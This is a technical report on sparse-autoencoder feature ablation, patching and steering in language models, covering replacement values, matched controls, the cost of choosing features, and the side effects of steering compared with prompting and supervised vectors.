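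They selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of all examples, and on most examples from nearly every version of the code. One SAE had nine such features. Setting all nine to zero at the last token reduced accuracy to 18.4%. They also ablated 20 control sets, each of nine features that fired about as often and as strongly. Accuracy then averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

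These nine features fire on nearly every prompt, so each answer loses almost all of them at once. That probably explains much of the difference from the name features, where each answer lost very few. The models, tasks and SAEs also differed.

The choice of SAE mattered a great deal. With another SAE on the same layer, the same procedure selected 25 features for this task, and ablating them left accuracy at 76.5%, against 93.4% for controls. On a sequence-copying task, ablating five features from that second SAE left accuracy at 95.7%, against 98.3% for controls. Someone who ran only this last test might well conclude that the features hardly matter.

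In all twelve combinations of task and SAE, ablating the selected features did more damage than ablating the average control set. The nine features are therefore jointly important for the task, though any one of them could be dispensable. Neither study selected features by readout weight, but the result from Hoang and colleagues shows that backups don't always protect an answer from the loss of a few features.

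### Choices that create or hide an effect

The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the feature's average over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference for attention heads by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

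A feature that is equally active on every prompt, like the always-on "Yes" feature in the invented numbers for Gemma 3, can have an effect under zero ablation but none under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the feature supports the answer on every prompt but does not explain why the answer differs from one prompt to another.

Whether an ablation yields a finding can depend on whether the component is set to zero or replaced with its average. In 2026, an independent researcher looked for the attention head that drives an induction feature in Gemma-2-2B, one that fires when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average raised it by 7%. The test covers only one layer of one model, and it measures how ablating a head affects a feature, whereas this report is concerned with the effect of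 ablating features on the model's answers. It still shows that zero ablation can suggest a connection that mean ablation doesn't support.

Mean ablation can have the same problem as zero ablation. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaced activations with values from other prompts, it found signs that different circuits specialise in different inputs. With zero ablation these signs vanished or reversed, and with mean ablation they were not statistically significant.

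*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components. Zero is easier to defend for most SAE features, which are off on most tokens, than for features that are nearly always on or for attention heads, whose output is almost never exactly zero. Another option is to draw replacement values from the feature's own activations elsewhere, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does in two ways. Replacing the values at every token can switch a feature on where it was off, while replacing them only where the feature fires changes only how strongly it fires.

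The effect of an ablation also depends on which tokens are edited. Munigety edited only the last token of the prompt, as did Hoang and colleagues. This leaves the feature's contributions at earlier tokens in place, and later attention layers can still carry them to the last token. Ablating the feature at every token prevents this but is a larger edit, which may disturb how the model processes the prompt.

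Deleting the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE missed, can have an effect of its own. In the accuracy test above, Hoang and colleagues added the error back. Li (2026) avoids the problem in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the activation. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), the baseline run also passes through the SAE, with every feature intact. The difference between the runs then comes from the ablated features, but both runs use a slightly damaged model because both contain the error.

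An ablation can miss an effect because the set of features is too small or too large. A few features may be too small a part of a mechanism that involves hundreds. A large set can include features that push the margin in opposite directions, as the 126 features in the truth-probe experiment did. Measuring the effect at several set sizes, separately for the features that favour each answer, helps to tell these cases apart.

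### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

Ablating a feature tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, given the replacement value and any remaining backups. Patching its activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the feature is sufficient. The change in the answer margin measures how much the feature contributes, which can be well above zero even if the feature is neither necessary nor sufficient.

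Patching and ablation can give very different results, as the name movers in GPT-2 small show. Munigety took the output of one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, from a prompt with one pair of names and patched it into the same sentence with another pair. This restored about 102% of the difference in margin between the two prompts. But in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating all three main name movers removed only 11% of the margin. By these tests, one of the heads is enough to produce the answer, even though the model can do without all three.

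Amplifying a feature is a looser test of sufficiency than patching, because the experimenter can push the activation far beyond its natural range. Producing a behaviour this way doesn't show that the feature produces it on ordinary prompts.

Patching also helps test whether backups explain an ablation's lack of effect. A backup that becomes active when a feature is missing can hide the effect of removing it, but there is no obvious reason it would hide the effect of adding one. The 200 "Yes" features in Gemma 3 27B had almost no effect when ablated or when patched in, so this kind of backup can't be the whole explanation for them. Later layers could weaken both effects by counteracting the change.

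### Controls for a test of readout ranking

A fair test compares the k features with the largest readout weights with other sets of k features that differ from them as little as possible in other respects. For a null result to count against the ranking, the experiment needs several controls:

- The control features should fire at the same positions, about as often and as strongly. A random draw from the whole dictionary is too easy to beat.
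- The edits should be about the same size. The quantity to match is the length of the whole vector that the ablation removes, ‖Σ a_i d_i‖. This also allows for contributions within a set that add up or cancel.
- There should be many random sets, since a single one may be unusual. The 20 sets that Hoang and colleagues used give both an average and a spread to compare with.
- The prompts that measure the effect should be different from those used to choose the layer, the number of features or the ranking, and some should have different wording. When Munigety reworded the sentences about names, the average effect of the features fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, even though they still fired strongly.
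- A set of the same size, chosen by measured effect on other prompts, should go through the same ablation. If even this set doesn't move the answer, the experiment can't show that the readout ranking chose badly.
- The outcome should include the margin as well as the share of flipped answers, so that a large starting margin doesn't hide a real shift.
- A separate check should look for general damage. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* ablates features that seem to signal grammatical errors, and requires the ablation to make ungrammatical sentences more likely while leaving grammatical ones nearly unchanged.

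Repeating the test with a second SAE trained from a different random seed would also be worthwhile. Li compared SAEs trained from different seeds on image models, matching their features one-to-one by the similarity of their directions. Ablating either feature of a pair changed the output in nearly the same way for only 12 to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. If language models behave similarly, a null result for one SAE's top features may not hold for another's.

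## Choosing features for an edit

A sensible procedure is to use gradient attribution to narrow a dictionary of thousands of features to a few dozen, then edit those features and measure the effects. Gradient attribution is accurate enough to produce the shortlist, but the features' actual effects can only be found by editing them.

### From an outcome to a shortlist

We have to choose an outcome and define an edit before scoring anything. For a choice between two answers, the outcome is the margin. For open-ended behaviour, we can use the gap in loss between an unwanted completion and an acceptable one, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. To define the edit, we have to choose the replacement value or steering strength, and which tokens to edit.

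Write g_τ for the gradient of the outcome at token τ and a_iτ for the activation of feature i there. The estimated change in the outcome on one prompt is then

- setting the feature to zero: −Σ a_iτ (d_i · g_τ)
- resetting it to a reference value c_iτ: Σ (c_iτ − a_iτ)(d_i · g_τ)
- adding s units of its direction: s Σ (d_i · g_τ)

where each sum runs over the edited tokens. The gradients are the same in all three formulas, so one backward pass per prompt scores every feature for every edit. The rankings can still differ greatly, since a feature that is equally active in the reference run scores zero on the second formula.

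The average over prompts should keep its sign, so that features with opposite effects stay on separate lists. The shortlist will miss some features, such as one whose removal switches on a later feature. Testing 50 randomly chosen active features alongside the 50 on the shortlist would show whether it misses many.

Readout weights help in interpreting the shortlisted features. A feature's top tokens suggest what it writes, and the sign of its readout weight predicts the direction of its direct effect. If the measured effect is in the opposite direction, most of it probably comes through later layers, and the feature's label is a poor guide to what the edit will do.

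### What each step costs

Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features and we have 200 prompts.

| Step | Computation |
|---|---|
| Rank all features by readout weight | One matrix product, no model runs |
| Rank all features by gradient attribution | 200 forward and 200 backward passes |
| Ablate each of 50 shortlisted features | 10,000 forward passes |
| Ablate every feature | 3,276,800 forward passes |

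A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient ranking takes about as much as 600 forward passes. Ranking the features and testing the shortlist together take the equivalent of 10,600 forward passes, or 0.3% of the computation needed to test every feature. On hardware that runs 20 forward passes a second, the two steps would take about nine minutes, while testing every feature would take about 46 hours.

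Two days of computing is reasonable for an important question about one layer. The exhaustive search can also skip any feature that doesn't fire on a given prompt. If 1,000 features fire on each prompt, 200,000 passes are enough. A search for steering features can't skip the inactive ones, because steering can switch on any feature.

Ablation takes much longer when the search covers many layers. The Gemma 3 study of injected thoughts had more than six million candidate features in 24 layers. Ablating each feature on 200 prompts would take over 1.2 billion forward passes, or about two years at the same speed. Gradient attribution would still need only 200 backward passes, because each pass reaches all the layers.

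### Testing features singly and together

The next step is to apply the intended edit to each shortlisted feature and measure the outcome. The best steering strength varies between features. *Steering LLMs?* tested 20 strengths for each feature on 20 instructions. It chose the strength using some of the instructions and scored it on the rest, over many random splits. Choosing and scoring on the same instructions would have inflated every feature's score.

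Testing features one at a time doesn't show what will happen when they are edited together, and the combined edit can damage the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B with three features, which the researchers labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting 500 units of any one feature's direction left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. When all three were subtracted at once, some replies kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but had meaningless codes in place of the content.

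A strict count found such codes in 7 of 72 replies. The joint edit was almost twice as long as a single one, so the researchers also tried 50 random directions that distorted the residual stream by a similar amount. Only 6 of those 2,400 replies contained the codes. Five other sets of three active features produced none in 360 replies, though they often damaged the text in other ways. Four of the seven replies from the joint edit came from the same recipe prompt, so the exact rate is uncertain. However, testing single features at the same strength would not have revealed the problem.

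Testing all 1,225 pairs from a shortlist of 50 features would take 245,000 passes. Testing the top 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 features as groups takes only 1,000 passes and shows where adding features stops helping, as it did for Liu and colleagues. A more thorough method starts with the best feature and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the combined effect. Building a set of ten this way takes 405 more tests, or 81,000 passes.

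The final test should use new prompts and the matched controls from the previous section. With 200 prompts, a flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between two sets of features may be due to chance.

### Why a good feature to amplify can be a poor one to remove

Zeroing a feature removes only its current activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on the prompts of interest but reaches 50 on other text. Zeroing it removes 2 units of its direction, while raising it to its usual maximum adds 48. Arad and colleagues added ten times the maximum to compute the output score, which would be 500 units here. If the model responded linearly, adding 500 units would have 250 times the effect of zeroing the feature.

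The model doesn't respond linearly to pushes that large, and the results can be poor. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments by Cassano and colleagues on image generators. The features correctly detected and located the target concept, but multiplying their activations pushed the model outside its normal range and left visible artifacts in 43 to 61% of images.

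A feature can also respond differently in the two directions. *Steering grids* added and subtracted the directions of the same features in Qwen3-1.7B:

| Feature's label and measured outcome | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer: replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Humans creating art: replies with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

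The second feature behaves much as we hoped, but adding 500 units of the disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers far more than subtracting 500 did. The model wrote about thought and self-examination instead. Much of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

Subtracting a feature can also introduce new behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 200 units of a similar feature reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, but raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. Here the text stayed as varied as before.

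Subtracting a fixed amount differs from ablation because it can push the stream well past the point where the feature's contribution is gone. The Query Lens experiments by Lee and colleagues come closer to comparing removal with amplification. Lee and colleagues zeroed and amplified the same features, and the effects of one poorly predicted the effects of the other.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a model adopts, prefers steering in both directions to ablation as a test of what a feature does, partly because redundancy can hide the effect of an ablation. That is a good reason to steer when the aim is to understand a feature. Someone who plans to ablate the feature still has to measure the effect of ablating it, because the answer won't change if redundancy compensates for the edit.

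### Suppressing French without removing it

In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, researchers ablated a single feature specific to French in Gemma 3. This suppressed the model's production of French, but the model still understood French, and its score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, held up. The researchers conclude that such edits bias what a model says without changing what it knows.

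Experiments on attention heads also separate the language of a text from its meaning. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports that ablating 1% of the heads in Gemma-3-12B, chosen for their role in setting the output language, made translations into French drift into English and other languages. Ablating a different 1%, chosen for their role in carrying meaning, left the output in French but with some of the content missing.

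Amplification can also change the output language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that modifying one feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched the output to another language with up to 90% success. *LangFIR* (2026) found that intermediate steering strengths in Gemma 3 1B gave the best balance between switching the language and preserving translation quality.

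The French result matters most to anyone who hopes to delete a dangerous capability. A model that has stopped writing French but still understands it can give the same content in English. So checking only that the unwanted output has disappeared can't show that the capability is gone. Researchers also need to test comprehension and other ways of asking for the same information.

The result doesn't prove that the ablated feature plays no part in understanding French, since other features may carry the same information. It also doesn't show that every feature edit is shallow. Output language may be unusually easy to separate from comprehension, because a model can switch languages without losing any knowledge.

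### Measuring side effects

The side effects of steering depend heavily on its strength. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), scores on MMLU and a harder version of it mostly held up at strengths below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and approached zero beyond that. Every steering method compared, including direct steering with SAE features, followed this pattern. These thresholds won't carry over to other models, because their residual stream vectors differ in length.

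The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared its method with other ways of steering by SAE features. When the researchers steered at every token, the model's MMLU scores collapsed under the best settings of the competing methods and it produced fragments of web addresses, while their own method had only small side effects. When they steered only at the last token of the prompt, the methods had comparable MMLU scores.

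An edit can raise average accuracy while spoiling answers that were already correct. If it corrects 30 answers and spoils 20 others, the accuracy score shows only the net gain of 10. *CorrSteer* (2025) proposes a "side effect ratio" to measure this damage. The ratio is low when steering improves results without degrading what already worked.

Common checks can also miss damaged text. *Steering grids* used a standard detector that looks for very short replies, repeated words and repeated characters. In one test, the detector found no problems, although the vocabulary was only about a third as varied as without steering and every reply failed a stricter check for repetition. Comparing the vocabulary of steered and unsteered replies to the same prompts is an easy way to catch this.

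*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how consistently 300 features in each of four models affected the logits, and how many features in a later layer they disturbed. The consistency score was the absolute cosine between a feature's effect in each context and its average effect, so a score of 1 means the logits always moved along the same line. In new contexts, average scores for groups of features ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, but only from 0.17 to 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan steered the features only weakly, so stronger steering might give different results.

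Duan also found that, in Llama, features with larger readout weights across the whole vocabulary tended to disturb more later features, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Larger edits may explain part of this correlation, because Duan added each decoder vector at its own length and longer vectors generally have larger readout weights.

To test whether side effects are predictable, Duan ranked unseen features by how cleanly they were expected to steer. In Llama, predictions based on several kinds of measurement, including readout weights, worked fairly well. The features predicted to steer most cleanly disturbed 0.21 later features per unit of effect on the logits, compared with 0.28 for those predicted to steer least cleanly. When the predictions used readout weights alone, the figures were 0.24 and 0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best predictor also varied between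 models, so this kind of screening can't replace measuring the side effects of the final edit.

### Feature edits compared with prompting and supervised vectors

Someone who only wants different output should probably try a prompt first. On AxBench, prompting scored about twice as high as SAE features chosen by output score. *Steering LLMs?* improved the selection by matching features to the tags people gave to Stack Exchange posts. It then discarded features with low output scores and chose a strength for each of the others. The resulting features came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting. The selection kept only the 50 best remaining matches between features and tags, so this result doesn't show how well SAEs would handle an arbitrary concept.

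Supervised vectors, which researchers train on examples of the desired behaviour, generally do better than SAE features when the target is a named concept, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. One supervised method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains interventions to mimic the effect of a prompt and varies their strength from token to token. The version that acts on every layer outscored both prompting and LoRA on AxBench for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

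AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and relevance. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on more measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They also tested the instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma 2 models. No method that edits activations expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall, not even the method that had beaten prompting on AxBench. On the 9B model, that method raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered normalised performance on the other measures by an average of 0.12.

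The overall comparison depends on how Yang and colleagues combine very different kinds of damage into one number. A user who cares about mathematics but not style might rank the methods differently. Yang and colleagues also found that trained interventions tended to balance benefits and side effects better than methods without such training, which include SAE features.

Editing activations still has the advantage of adjustable strength, so users can make the model express a concept more strongly than prompting does if they accept the extra damage. Feature edits also help show which parts of a model produce an answer. A prompt can change thousands of activations at once, so we learn little about any one of them when the prompt works.
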